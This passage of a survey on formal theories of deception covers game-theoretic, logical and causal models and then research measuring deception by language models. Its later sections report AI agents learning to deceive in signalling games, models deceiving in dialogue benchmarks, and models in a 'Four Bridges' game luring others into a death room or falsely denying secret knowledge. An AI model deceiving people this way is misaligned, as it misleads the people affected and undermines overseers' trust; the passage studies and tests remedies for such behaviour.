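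The sceptic's rule moves her belief in the right direction only in the bottom row, and even there it makes her certain when her evidence supports a probability of only 0.6. With trust of 0.7, she would still believe the opposite of what the seller says under this rule, although his statement would have a 70 per cent chance of being true. When safe and unsafe cars are equally common, a buyer has reason to lean towards the opposite only if she thinks the speaker is honest less than half the time and that dishonest speakers reliably invert the truth.

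A game theorist would derive the dishonest sellers' behaviour from what they want rather than assume one of the three rows. The payoffs from the first section do not determine this behaviour when only 40 per cent of sellers are honest, because in every row but the middle one the buyer refuses to buy whatever the seller says. Suppose instead that the buyer offers a price equal to her probability that the car is safe, and that dishonest sellers want the highest price.

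Inverting the truth then cannot last. With the probabilities in the bottom row, a car described as "not safe" sells for 0.6 and one described as "safe" sells for 0.4. Dishonest sellers with unsafe cars, who invert the truth by saying "safe", would earn more by saying "not safe". But if every dishonest seller said "not safe", only honest sellers with safe cars would say "safe". The price of a car described as "safe" would rise to 1, and all the dishonest sellers would switch to saying "safe". That leads to the top row, where "safe" earns 0.625 and "not safe" earns nothing, so nobody gains by changing.

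In other equilibria, dishonest sellers mix their answers so that either one leaves her probability that the car is safe at one half. In none of them does hearing "not safe" raise that probability. The sceptical buyer's mistake therefore depends on her expecting a kind of liar that these payoffs would not produce. A seller who wants her to buy gains nothing by falsely warning her about a good car unless he expects her to believe the opposite of what he says.

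The reputational motive Morris describes gives a buyer some reason to doubt a warning. Suppose that good mechanics call one in four safe cars unsafe, to avoid looking like salesmen, and that bad ones always say "safe". If a mechanic calls a car unsafe, it still has a one-in-five chance of being safe. The buyer should be less sure that the car is unsafe than if good mechanics always told the truth, but she still shouldn't buy it.

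## Biased hearers

The sceptical buyer who took "not safe" to mean "safe" reasoned incorrectly, and would have done so even if she had trusted the seller exactly the right amount. According to Sarkadi, logics of deception cannot represent this kind of bias. Standard game theory leaves it out too, because players in equilibrium know one another's strategies and apply Bayes' rule correctly.

### Bias, distrust and ignorance

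A bias pushes beliefs away from what the evidence supports in a predictable direction. Suppose again that half of the cars are safe, 40 per cent of sellers are honest and the others always say "safe". A buyer who knows this should think that a car described as safe has a 62.5 per cent chance of being safe. If she buys one and the brakes fail, she was unlucky. If she wrongly thinks that only 10 per cent of sellers are honest, her estimate falls to 53 per cent, but she has reasoned correctly from poor information. She is biased if she knows the right figures but is still 90 per cent sure that a car described as safe is safe.

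Communication researchers have studied this kind of credulity. According to Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people do not normally consider whether a speaker might be lying. They believe what they hear unless something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie, a shifty manner, a story that conflicts with known facts, or a warning from someone else.

Levine thinks the default serves people well, because most speakers are honest most of the time. If 95 statements in 100 are true, a hearer who believes all of them is wrong five times. If she believes everything said by a dealer who lies half the time, she is wrong half the time. Whether the default harms her therefore depends on how often the speakers she meets lie, and she will not adjust it unless she notices a trigger.

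To include such a hearer in a game, a modeller has to drop the assumption that the hearer knows the speaker's strategy. Economists have done this in at least two ways.

### Players who take messages literally

In 1944 the Allies placed a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary to suggest that they would land at Calais, and then landed in Normandy. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, finds it puzzling that the Germans let an easily faked message from an enemy influence them. He also finds it puzzling that the Allies, if they expected the trick to work, didn't feint at Normandy and attack Calais, the more valuable target.

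*Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford 2001, published as an article in 2003) presents a model that accounts for both. An attacker announces a target, which does not itself affect either side's payoff, and then attacks Calais or Normandy while the defender guards one of them. Suppose the attacker gains 1.4 from an undefended Calais, 1 from an undefended Normandy and nothing from a defended target, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. If both are fully rational, the announcement fools nobody because the defender ignores it. Both sides randomise, and the attacker gains 0.58 on average.

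Crawford then adds players who follow simple rules. The simplest attacker tells the truth, and the simplest defender believes it. A slightly cleverer attacker expects to be believed, so he lies. A slightly cleverer defender expects lies, so she assumes the opposite of what she hears. An attacker who expects her to do this tells the truth again. At every level of this reasoning, the defender either believes the message or inverts it. The attackers either lie or tell the truth, but they all attack Calais.

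Sophisticated players know how common each rule is and respond as well as they can. Suppose that 30 per cent of attackers are truth-tellers, 50 per cent are liars and 20 per cent are sophisticated. Crawford's conditions then give the following result for a particular mix of defenders:

| Defender | Share of defenders | Guards after "Calais" | Guards after "Normandy" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
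| Believer | 50% | Calais | Normandy | 0.90 |
| Inverter | 20% | Normandy | Calais | 0.42 |
| Sophisticated | 30% | Calais | Calais | 0.20 |

A sophisticated attacker who says "Normandy" and attacks Calais beats only the believers, for an average gain of 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7. If he says "Calais" and attacks Normandy, he beats both the believers and the sophisticated defenders, for a gain of 0.8, so he chooses this option, as the Allies did.

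When the sophisticated defender hears "Calais", she knows that the speaker is either a truth-teller or a sophisticated attacker, with odds of three to two in favour of a truth-teller. She guards Calais because she loses 0.4 on average by doing so and would lose 0.84 by guarding Normandy. If the attack comes in Normandy, her choice was still reasonable given the odds, like that of a poker player who calls or folds at the right rate. The believer was certain that the attack would come at Calais, so she is the one the attacker has deceived in the ordinary sense. Inverters escape this trick by accident, but they lose to truth-tellers, as Cao Cao lost to Kongming.

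The result depends on how common each type is. If inverters stay at 20 per cent and believers rise above about 57 per cent, a sophisticated attacker does better by saying "Normandy" and attacking Calais. If sophisticated players are common enough on both sides, their strategies cancel out any gain from deception, and every type gets the same payoff as in the standard analysis.

Crawford assumes the naive rules rather than deriving them, so one could object that experience would teach believers to stop believing. He replies that sophisticated players would multiply only until they no longer did better than naive ones, and the two could then coexist. That explains how naive players might survive in a population, but not why a believer who keeps losing would go on believing.

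### Correct averages and wrong conclusions

*Towards a Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2005) answers that objection with a hearer who learns from experience. Everything she has learned is true, but she has sorted it into categories that are too broad. Social psychologists call a related bias the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to underestimate how much a situation explains someone's behaviour. In one study, people who had to answer difficult quiz questions concluded that they knew less than the questioners, even though the questioners had chosen the questions from their own specialist knowledge.

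One of Ettinger and Jehiel's examples, about the popular belief that liars avoid eye contact, fits the car sale well. Suppose that 40 per cent of sellers are straightforward and look everyone in the eye. The rest are manipulative and slightly dislike eye contact, so they make it only when they have something to gain, which is in a quarter of their conversations. The buyer has correctly noticed that manipulative people make eye contact one time in four. When a seller looks her in the eye, she calculates the probability that he is straightforward as 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6), or 73 per cent.

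The right answer is 40 per cent, because every seller makes eye contact during a sale. She used the rate of eye contact among manipulative people in general, when she needed the rate among those trying to sell her a car. If she buys only from sellers who are more than two-thirds likely to be straightforward, the trick works. It would fail if sales made up more than a third of manipulative people's conversations, because the general rate would then be high enough to stop her from buying.

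Another example shows a player paying to build a false impression and then cashing it in. Two players meet for two rounds, and the numbers are what the column player pays the row player in each:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 5 | 3 |
| Middle | 0 | 7 |
| Bottom | 5.5 | 0 |

Half of the row players are rational. The other half are simple: they know only how often the column player chooses each column over the whole game, and they always play the top row. The column player can't tell which kind she faces. For each kind she knows how often it plays each row on average, but not how this differs between rounds. In the equilibrium that Ettinger and Jehiel describe, the game goes like this:

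1. The rational row player opens with the top row and plays the middle row in the second round. The column player's averages are therefore "always top" for simple players and "half top, half middle" for rational ones, and both are correct.
2. In the first round she expects the top row with probability ¾, so she chooses left and pays 5. The rational player could have had 5.5 from the bottom row, and gives up the half point to look simple.
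3. Having seen the top row, she raises her probability that he is simple from ½ to ⅔. She now expects the top row with probability ⅚ and chooses right, which she thinks will cost her 3.67 on average instead of 4.17.
4. The rational player switches to the middle row and collects 7.

Both kinds of row player always open with the top row, so the opening move gives the column player no evidence about which kind she faces. The true probability of the top row in the second round is ½. She loses 5 on average in that round by choosing right, and would have lost 2.5 by choosing left. Over the two rounds she loses 10 on average, although a rational player in her place could have kept the loss to 7.78. The rational row player earns 12 and the simple one earns 8.

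A believer in Crawford's model who kept records would discover that attackers often lie. More records of the same kind would not help the column player in Ettinger and Jehiel's model, because her averages are already correct. She would have to start a separate record for each round. Ettinger and Jehiel also point out that Crawford's naive players make no inferences, whereas their column player updates by Bayes' rule and is fooled because of the inputs she uses.

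The same mechanism works without a zero-sum conflict. Ettinger and Jehiel apply it to bargaining in their 2010 article, *A Theory of Deception*, and find a deceptive tactic that is hard to explain if everyone is fully rational. In the earlier working paper, a bargainer who behaves nicely early on can mislead the other side about how much more he will concede.

The modeller still decides which situations the hearer lumps together, and with enough freedom could fit almost any mistake. *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts* (Jehiel, 2026) discusses explaining where the groupings come from as a possible next step for the theory.

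### Credulity in the laboratory

In experiments on cheap talk, people are more honest and more trusting than equilibrium predicts. Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, had 92 participants, mostly UCLA undergraduates, play a version of Crawford and Sobel's game in three main sessions. The sender saw a number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent the receiver a message about it. The receiver then chose a whole number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the sender's number, while the sender earned most if the receiver's choice was higher than that number by a known amount. No two participants were paired more than once.

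Cai and Wang measured honesty by the correlation between the true number and the message, and trust by the correlation between the message and the receiver's choice. The predictions come from the most informative equilibrium:

| Gap | Honesty: predicted, actual | Trust: predicted, actual | Receiver's average points: predicted, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.97 | 110.0, 101.8 |
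| 1.2 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92 | 95.4, 93.5 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.79 | 87.4, 83.7 |
| 4 | 0.00, 0.39 | 0.00, 0.54 | 71.6, 65.8 |

With a gap of 4, the messages should have been worthless and the receiver should always have chosen 5. But when the message was "5", the true number averaged 3.25, so a receiver who knew how senders behaved could have chosen about 3. Instead, receivers as a group earned less than if they had ignored every message, and senders earned more than predicted. There was no sign of learning, even in a session of 31 rounds.

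However, receivers may have lost those points through ordinary carelessness rather than gullibility. With a gap of 0.5, they had every reason to believe the sender, yet they fell short of the prediction by even more.

*Pinocchio's Pupil* (Wang, Spezio and Camerer 2009) provides better evidence. The numbers in its experiment ran from 1 to 5, the gap was 0, 1 or 2, and participants played 45 rounds with changing partners while a headset tracked the sender's eyes. As Crawford reports the results, senders exaggerated in the direction that suited them, but their messages still rose with the true number. Receivers chose numbers that were too high, both by the standard of equilibrium and as responses to what these senders actually did. Carelessness alone would not obviously produce errors that lean towards what the sender wants.

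The usual explanation, like Crawford's model of D-Day, starts with a truthful sender and a trusting receiver. Senders then exaggerate and receivers discount in turn, as with the mechanic's repair estimates. People stop after a few steps, so some of the original honesty and trust remains. Cai and Wang could classify about three-quarters of their participants by the number of steps they took.

The eye-tracking data support this account. Senders looked at their own payoffs more than at the receiver's, and each type tended to look at the payoffs its style of reasoning would require. Their pupils also widened more when they told bigger lies. This could reflect guilt or mental effort, and Wang and colleagues think effort is the more likely explanation, given where the senders looked.

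If lying makes people feel guilty, a cost of lying like the one in Kartik's model could explain the senders' honesty. It explains the receivers' behavior less well, because a rational receiver who faces unusually honest senders should believe them more, but only as much as their honesty warrants. Cai and Wang offer another explanation, in which players have correct beliefs about one another but choose somewhat at random, making a mistake less often the more it would reduce their payoff. This explanation fits their data quite well, so their experiment on its own cannot establish that receivers hold biased beliefs.

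The basic finding has held up in later work. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar behaviour among Taiwanese participants in both the five-number game and a simpler three-number game. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* tested whether people exaggerate because they can send only numbers. Senders who could write freely still exaggerated and still revealed more than equilibrium predicts, and free writing benefited senders more than receivers.

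Models with fully rational hearers correctly predict that people communicate less as their interests diverge, and the average payoffs in Cai and Wang's experiment are close to the predicted ones. But the models are wrong about how much a particular hearer will believe, which matters most to anyone estimating how many people a lie will fool. Truth-default theory does not fit perfectly either. Receivers knew exactly what the sender stood to gain, which should trigger suspicion according to the theory. They became warier as their interests diverged from the sender's, but not wary enough.

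### Wary attackers

A receiver in these experiments has to respond to the message. A hacker who suspects that a machine is a decoy can leave it alone. Turner, Guidetti and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception*, propose a formula for that choice:

(B − S) − R(E − D)

B is the attacker's belief that the target is worth exploiting, S is their scepticism about whether it is what it seems, E is their experience with decoys, D is how convincing the deception is, and R is how thoroughly they have scouted the target. An attack is more likely when the result is higher. Scouting matters because attackers cannot recognise a familiar trick, or fall for a good one, on a machine they have not examined.

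For attackers who did not know about the decoys, Turner and colleagues set the values at B = 0.85, S = 0.15, R = 1.5, E = 0.9 and D = 0.8. The result is 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55, and nearly all attackers engaged in simulations with random variation around these values. For warned attackers, they lowered belief and raised scepticism, which reduced the result to 0.25, but 97 per cent still engaged.

These figures agree with earlier experiments in which participants attacked decoys at high rates even after a warning. The agreement is weak support for the model, because Turner and colleagues inferred the values they used from those same experiments, which did not report percentages to compare with theirs. They also define R as lying between 0 and 1 but use values from 1.1 to 1.7, although capping R at 1 would not change the sign of any result. They describe the simulations as a check on the model's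 logic and plan to test the model in hacking contests.

The formula has a more basic problem in the control case, where there is no deception. With D at 0 and an experienced attacker, it gives −1.07, which means no attack. Turner and colleagues take this to match the low decoy activity in a control group. But a real server involves no deception either, so if the formula applied to real servers, experienced attackers would avoid them and attack convincing decoys. The formula also has no standard of correct belief, so it can describe a sceptical attacker but can't distinguish bias from good judgment.

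### Writing a bias in logic

Logicians have had a version of truth-default for some time. Van Ditmarsch's charitable hearer, for example, ranks truth above bluffing and bluffing above lying. Another of his hearers is even closer to Levine's theory. She accepts everything except what contradicts her beliefs, so contradiction is her only trigger for disbelief.

Default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, can handle the other triggers. Its rules hold unless something blocks them. Let t stand for "something has made the buyer suspicious". The rule is then:

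B_b C_sb p : ¬t / B_b p

Under a default rule, the buyer believes the car is safe if she believes the seller has told her so and she can consistently assume that nothing has made her suspicious. If she then learns that he is paid on commission, and the modeller has listed this as a trigger for suspicion, the rule no longer applies and she loses the belief. Because the rule requires only an absence of suspicion, a complete stranger can deceive her, whereas a hearer in Liau's logic of trust must trust the speaker before she believes him. Raymond Perrault used default rules in 1990 to describe how hearers respond to assertions, including insincere ones.

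Other logicians model people who don't draw every conclusion that follows from their beliefs. In *The Logic of Fast and Slow Thinking* (2021), Solaki, Berto and Smets describe agents who take in new information quickly, using what they already believe, but for whom each further step of reasoning takes cognitive effort. They apply the logic to three psychological biases: stereotyping, framing effects and anchoring, in which an initial figure pulls later estimates towards it. This refutes the strong reading of Sarkadi's charge, that no logic could represent bias.

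Neither Solaki and colleagues nor van Ditmarsch supplies a logic of deceiving biased people. Solaki and colleagues have no deceiver in their model. Van Ditmarsch has one, but he presents the hearer's charity as a normal way to interpret people, and his logic doesn't represent how often people lie, so charity cannot count as an error in it. Adding the probabilities that Bjorndahl and Halpern use would let a logician state that the buyer is 90 per cent sure when the evidence supports 62.5 per cent. To explain why the seller chose to exploit that error, the model would also need to include what he gains from the sale.

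## Models that join belief, intention and payoff

A logician can state that a seller intends a buyer to believe his car is safe, and a game theorist can work out whether claiming it is safe will earn the seller a sale. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) does both in one model. It starts from a game and works out what the players believe and intend from how they would act if the game were slightly different.

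### The car sale as a causal diagram

A structural causal game is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Chance variables describe the world, such as whether the car is safe. Decision variables are the players' choices, and payoff variables are what each player gets. A solid arrow means one variable affects another, and a dotted arrow into a decision means the player sees that variable before choosing. The modeller fills in the probabilities and payoffs. The players choose how to respond to what they see, and the modeller looks for an equilibrium.

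Ward and colleagues' main example is a war game, but its structure also fits the car sale. Suppose that nine cars in ten are safe. The seller sees which kind he has and says "safe" or "not safe". The buyer hears him and either buys or walks away. The seller gets 2 if she buys and another 1 if he has told the truth, so he mildly prefers honesty. As in the first section, the buyer gets 1 for a safe car, −2 for an unsafe one and 0 for walking away.

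In one equilibrium every seller says "safe", and the buyer buys if she hears "safe" and walks away if she hears "not safe". She learns nothing from hearing "safe", but she buys because she already thinks the car is 90 per cent likely to be safe and needs a probability of only two thirds to buy. A seller with an unsafe car gets a payoff of 2 by lying and would get 1 by telling the truth.

### Belief as a way of acting

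In this approach, an agent believes a proposition if she acts as though she knew it was true and would have acted differently had she known it was false. To test whether the buyer believes a car is safe, the modeller adds a dotted arrow from the car's condition to her decision, which lets her see the condition. In this altered game she buys safe cars and refuses unsafe ones. In the original game she buys every car, just as she would if she saw it was safe. She therefore believes that each car is safe, and she is wrong about one in ten.

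Here the payoffs determine how high a probability must be to count as a belief. The buyer buys the car when her probability that it is safe is above two thirds, so above that threshold she counts as believing it is safe. The analysis of the poker bluff gave no basis for setting such a threshold.

### Intention as a reason for choosing

An agent intends an effect if the agent made the choice in order to secure it. The test is whether the agent would have chosen differently if the effect had been guaranteed. If the buyer had already decided to buy, a seller with an unsafe car would get 3 for telling the truth and 2 for lying, so he would tell the truth. Since he lies when the sale is not guaranteed, he intends the lie to make her buy.

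Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, turn this into an inequality. Let π be the policy the agent follows and π̂ an alternative. The agent intends the outcomes of some variables Y in some situations W if:

expected payoff of π ≤ expected payoff of π̂, with Y fixed in W at the values π would produce

Y and W must also be as small as possible, so that removing anything from either would make the inequality fail.

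For the car, π is "always say safe", π̂ is "tell the truth", and the buyer's rule is unchanged. The seller earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 on average by lying and 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 by being honest. If the buyer were certain to take the unsafe cars, an honest seller would earn 3, which is more than 2.9. The seller therefore intends the sale when the car is unsafe. An honest seller sells the safe cars anyway, so guaranteeing those sales too would change nothing, and the requirement that W be small excludes them.

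The same requirement separates what people intend from what they only foresee. In one of the 2024 paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would not light the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, but he would still light it if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends the payout but not the damage to the car. Modal logics such as BIC can also make this distinction, but they take intention as a basic operator, whereas in the 2024 paper it follows from the payoffs.

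### Deception, and cases that do not count

The definition of deception combines these two notions. In the 2023 paper, S deceives T about a proposition φ if:

1. S intends to bring about T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

A seller with an unsafe car meets all three conditions. He intends the customer to buy the car, and she wrongly believes that it is safe. He does not believe that it is safe. He says "safe" whether or not it is, and under this definition an agent has no belief about a fact that does not affect its behaviour.

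By that reasoning he does not believe that the car is unsafe either, even though he has looked at it. Under the modal definitions he would be a liar, but under the behavioural test he is a bullshitter. His intention also differs, since in the modal formula I_s B_b p he intends her to believe p, while here he intends her to buy the car.

Ward and colleagues test the definition on cases that should not count as deception. In one, a submarine honestly signals the position of a minefield to another, but noise garbles the message and the second submarine ends up with the wrong position. This is not deception because the signaller did not intend that result. In another, a tennis umpire whose eyesight is 99 per cent accurate sincerely calls a ball in when it was out. This is not deception either, because the umpire intends the player to accept the call but also believes it.

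False beliefs that arise as a side effect are harder to classify, and the researchers changed their answer. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) defined deception without intention. In its example, an AI system reports whether a diamond is still in a vault. The system is rewarded only for accuracy, so it gives the position in incomprehensibly precise coordinates, and the human operator learns nothing. Under the 2022 definition, the system has an incentive to deceive her, because a plain answer would have changed what she did. Under the 2023 definition, it is not deceiving her, because it gains nothing from her decision and would send the same coordinates if that decision were already fixed.

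The 2022 definition even covers a sender who blocks a report that the sender has not read. Ward and colleagues see this breadth as both a strength and a weakness. A system that passes the broad test offers more assurance, which matters where safety is critical, but when a system fails, it is harder to tell from the result why it behaves as it does.

They also prove that if the sender affects the receiver's payoff only through the receiver's decision, no policy gives the receiver a higher average payoff than a truthful one. The car sale meets this condition. The buyer would get an average payoff of 0.9 from an honest seller, because she would take only the safe cars, compared with 0.7 from the seller who always says "safe".

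### Training agents not to deceive

The definition refers only to behaviour in a specified game, so a program can check whether an agent's behaviour meets it. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, wrote a program that tests the conditions for deception in every situation in a game. They then trained a signalling agent in two small games, with and without safeguards.

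One was the war game, in which a signaller with a weak army can pretend to be strong. Without safeguards, the agent learned to deceive. When the researchers cut the causal path from the signaller's action to the other player's decision during training, the agent learned to be honest. For the car seller, this would mean learning as if his words had no effect on the sale, which leaves only the small reward for telling the truth.

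In the other game, a signaller sees a number (0, 1 or 2) and reports it to a receiver, who bets on it. Usually the signaller gains only if the bet is right, but one time in ten it gains more if the receiver bets on the wrong number. Cutting the path failed here because the signaller could gain only by influencing the receiver, so it learned nothing useful. Another safeguard, shielding, worked in both games. It rejects any new policy that the program classifies as deceptive and keeps the last safe one. With shielding, the signaller still learned to report the number honestly.

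Sahbane and colleagues call this a proof of concept. Both games last a single round, the receiver's policy never changes, and shielding needs a safe policy to begin with. Checking every situation would also become infeasible in larger games.

### Can behaviour reveal a mind?

Ward and colleagues concede that an observer may not be able to identify beliefs and intentions from behaviour. The seller who always says "safe" acts the same whether he knows about the brakes or never looked. An observer could learn more by seeing him in other situations, for instance by asking him to drive the car down a steep hill. In theory, such observations can reveal a lot. The 2024 paper cites a result by Richens and Everitt that an agent's behaviour reveals the correct causal model of its environment if the agent adapts well enough to changes in that environment. Real systems adapt less well than this, to varying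 degrees.

The definitions also need a causal model, which the observer is not given outside toy games. The 2024 paper partly addresses this with a definition of intention that does not require knowing the agent's payoffs. The observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. Ward and colleagues prove that this definition matches the payoff-based one if the agent always chooses optimally and changes its policy only for a strict gain.

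The behavioural version of the test was tried on the language model GPT-4. A user who reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin was told to call an ambulance and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Because of this change, GPT-4 had, by the test, intended to get the user an ambulance. In another conversation, GPT-4 had the goal of making the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but carried on if the user said "apple".

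In a third conversation, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. A more likely explanation is that the extra sentence drew attention to what the text was, so the observer meant to fix one variable but changed another as well. Ward and colleagues explicitly assume that the observer and agent share a causal model and that the observer can intervene on it as needed, and that assumption fails here.

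The objection that functional belief is not really belief is most serious in the car buyer's case. Suppose she would lose 20 instead of 2 by buying an unsafe car. She would then need to be more than 95 per cent sure that the car was safe before buying it, so if she is only 90 per cent sure, she does not buy. She would also not buy if she knew the car was unsafe, and she would buy if she knew it was safe. By the definition, she therefore believes the car is unsafe, even though she is 90 per cent sure it is safe.

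Ward and colleagues knowingly equate belief with what philosophers call acceptance, which is acting as though one were certain. They argue that this notion is the relevant one when agents have incentives to influence one another's behaviour, and that it avoids disputes about whether AI systems have minds. Their argument is reasonable for a deceiver who cares only about the sale. But the buyer's cautious refusal is not a belief in the ordinary sense, so a modeller who wants to represent what the buyer thinks still needs the buyer's probability.

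Language models also pose a practical difficulty. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that their beliefs depend on context far more than those of people or animals. An experimenter who changes the prompt to see how a model would act if φ were false may change its beliefs, cause it to role-play, or give it a reason to mislead, and it is hard to tell which has happened. Some philosophers also hold that believing a proposition requires an internal structure that represents it, which behavioural tests alone could not establish.

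### Scoring deception by its effect on the listener

Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a continuous measure might be more precise than their yes-or-no beliefs. Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, propose one for conversations that unfold over several steps. They use a POMDP in which the hidden state includes the listener's beliefs and her assumptions about how the speaker talks. The score is her regret:

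regret = her expected reward without the conversation − her expected reward with it

(The printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, but the accompanying text shows that positive regret is meant to indicate deception.) A speaker with a negative score is altruistic, and one with a score of zero is neutral. The modeller can define the listener's reward as the outcome of her decision, the accuracy of her beliefs or a mixture of the two.

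Suppose half of the cars are safe. The buyer would have walked away at those odds, but the seller talks her into buying an unsafe car. Her outcome is −2 instead of 0, so the regret is 2. A false statement can also produce zero or negative regret, for example when a seller inflates a car's score by exactly the two points that buyers expect.

The two approaches classify the sale in the causal diagram differently. The buyer thinks the car is 90 per cent likely to be safe both before and after she hears "safe", and she would have bought it anyway, so her regret is zero by either standard. Ward and colleagues count her as deceived because an honest seller would have stopped her from buying an unsafe car. Like them, Sobel rejected the receiver's prior belief as a baseline. Alon and colleagues also use regret, but they compare the victim's decision with that of an agent who can recognise the trick.

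Regret does not depend on what the speaker intends or knows, so a mechanic who makes an honest mistake scores the same as a dishonest one who causes the same loss.

To test whether the score matches ordinary judgement, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 50 people to rate 1,500 short interactions for deceptiveness on a scale of 1 to 5. The table shows how these ratings correlate with each score and with GPT-4's ratings of the same interactions.

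| Conversation | Regret about outcomes | Regret about beliefs | Both combined | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a house | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Small talk between colleagues | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

People's ratings followed the damage to the listener's beliefs more closely than the damage to her interests. The combined score did best, though it had an advantage because a regression set its weights. Even for the house sale, it accounted for only about half the variation in the ratings. The researchers leave open how to judge a speaker who makes the listener's beliefs slightly worse overall but improves the ones that matter to her decision.

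### Measuring deception in language models

Researchers who study language models have mostly kept the conditions these definitions place on the listener and dropped the speaker's intention. *AI Deception*, the November 2025 survey, takes its definition from research on animal signals. The definition requires an actual or potential benefit to the sender (see the first section). It also requires that the receiver's action be a reasonable response to what the receiver believes, and that this belief differ from the sender's.

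This definition classifies behaviour but does not score it. The survey uses it to separate deception from hallucination, in which a model produces false content without gaining from anyone's reaction. The definition does not depend on the sender's intention, but it still refers to what the sender believes, which an observer has to infer. Like several of the modal definitions, it does not require the receiver's belief to be false.

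*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) criticises a similar behavioural definition by Park and colleagues. The definition may be useful for classifying risks, but a model that meets it has not necessarily chosen an output because the output would mislead someone. If a person designs a system to mislead, the deceptive aim may belong to the person. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) therefore looks for intention in the design of a deceptive algorithm, and asks whether the algorithm has its structure because that structure causes a given outcome.

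A numerical measure comes from Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*. They call it belief misalignment. The facts of a situation form a list of ones and zeros, φ, and the listener's beliefs form a matching list of probabilities, b. After n statements by the speaker, the score is:

(distance from φ to b after the conversation − distance from φ to b before it) ÷ n

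The distance is the sum of the gaps for each fact, so a harmless admission can cancel out a dangerous lie. The seller from the section on theory of mind could exploit this. His car is unsafe and its radio is broken, and the buyer starts at 50 per cent on both "the car is safe" and "the radio works", so the distance is 1. He admits that the radio is broken, which lowers her probability that it works to 10 per cent. He then claims that the car is safe, which raises her probability that it is safe to 90 per cent. The distance is still 1, so his score is zero.

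In the experiments, one language model tried to persuade another in four settings, including a house showing and a charity appeal, and a third model estimated the listener's beliefs from the transcript. Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations for deceptiveness. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.67 for asking a language model whether each statement was deceptive. A measure of how far the listener's beliefs moved, whether toward truth or falsehood, correlated at 0.74, and a difference of 0.05 is small for 60 conversations.

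The eight models, among them GPT-4o-mini and versions of Llama 3.1, deceived in about 26 per cent of turns without being instructed to. That figure matches the average of the yes-or-no verdicts, not the belief scores. Instruction training did not reliably help. In the house showing, it raised the largest Llama model's score from 0.20 to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. Abdulhai and colleagues then trained a smaller Llama model with a penalty for belief misalignment. It scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-trained version, but its average task reward was also lower, at 0.40 instead of 0.53.

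Measures based only on outcomes can fail to distinguish between models. *The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025) had language models play a game in which three traitors, instructed to deceive, try to survive among seven faithful players. All three models tested received the maximum score for how often the traitors got faithful players eliminated. Yet 93 per cent of the traitors survived when GPT-4o played every part, compared with 33 per cent for each of the other two models.

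### Four Bridges

Casey, Simeone and colleagues (November 2026) gave no such instruction in *Four Bridges*. In their game, four AI agents choose among four rooms. Three hold food, and the fourth is a "death room". An agent scores 2 for having a food room to itself, 1 for sharing with one other agent, 0 for sharing with two or more, and −1 for entering the death room. One agent knows which room is which, and its prompt describes this knowledge as secret. At least two agents must share a food room unless one enters the death room, in which case the other three can each have their own.

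Three language models label every message without being told who sent it or which room is deadly. Fixed rules then combine the labels with the room choices to classify the informed agent's behaviour. It counts as deceptive if the agent proposes the death room to someone, makes a false statement about the rooms or its own knowledge, offers to take the death room but goes elsewhere, or keeps quiet. Casey and colleagues note that this definition is broader than the one by Ward and colleagues, because leaving others uninformed is enough.

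Eight frontier models each played the informed agent 49 times. They behaved deceptively in 73 per cent of runs, ranging from 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100 per cent for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. The two Claude models usually proposed the death room to another agent, while Grok 4.6 mostly stayed silent or went along with a plan that sent someone there. Grok's rate would be much lower under a definition that requires a false statement or an active lure.

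When all the agents knew that one of them was informed, but not which one, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 90 per cent to zero. However, the number of runs with false statements rose from one to 42, and nearly all of these statements were denials of having the information. Telling the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal substantially changed the deception rate only for Claude Opus 5, where it fell from 100 to 76 per cent.

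The game also served to test remedies for deception. An open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, deceived in 86 per cent of runs. Shifting its internal activations towards honesty eliminated the deception at the strongest setting, and training it to be honest under adversarial pressure cut the rate to 6 per cent.

Casey and colleagues acknowledge that these rates come from a single game in which agents are told to maximise their score, and that models may treat deception as less serious in a game than in real use. They had people check the classification on only 24 runs, with 85 per cent agreement.

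The measures for language models differ in how much of each mind they capture:

| Measure | Speaker's belief | Listener's belief | Speaker's intention |
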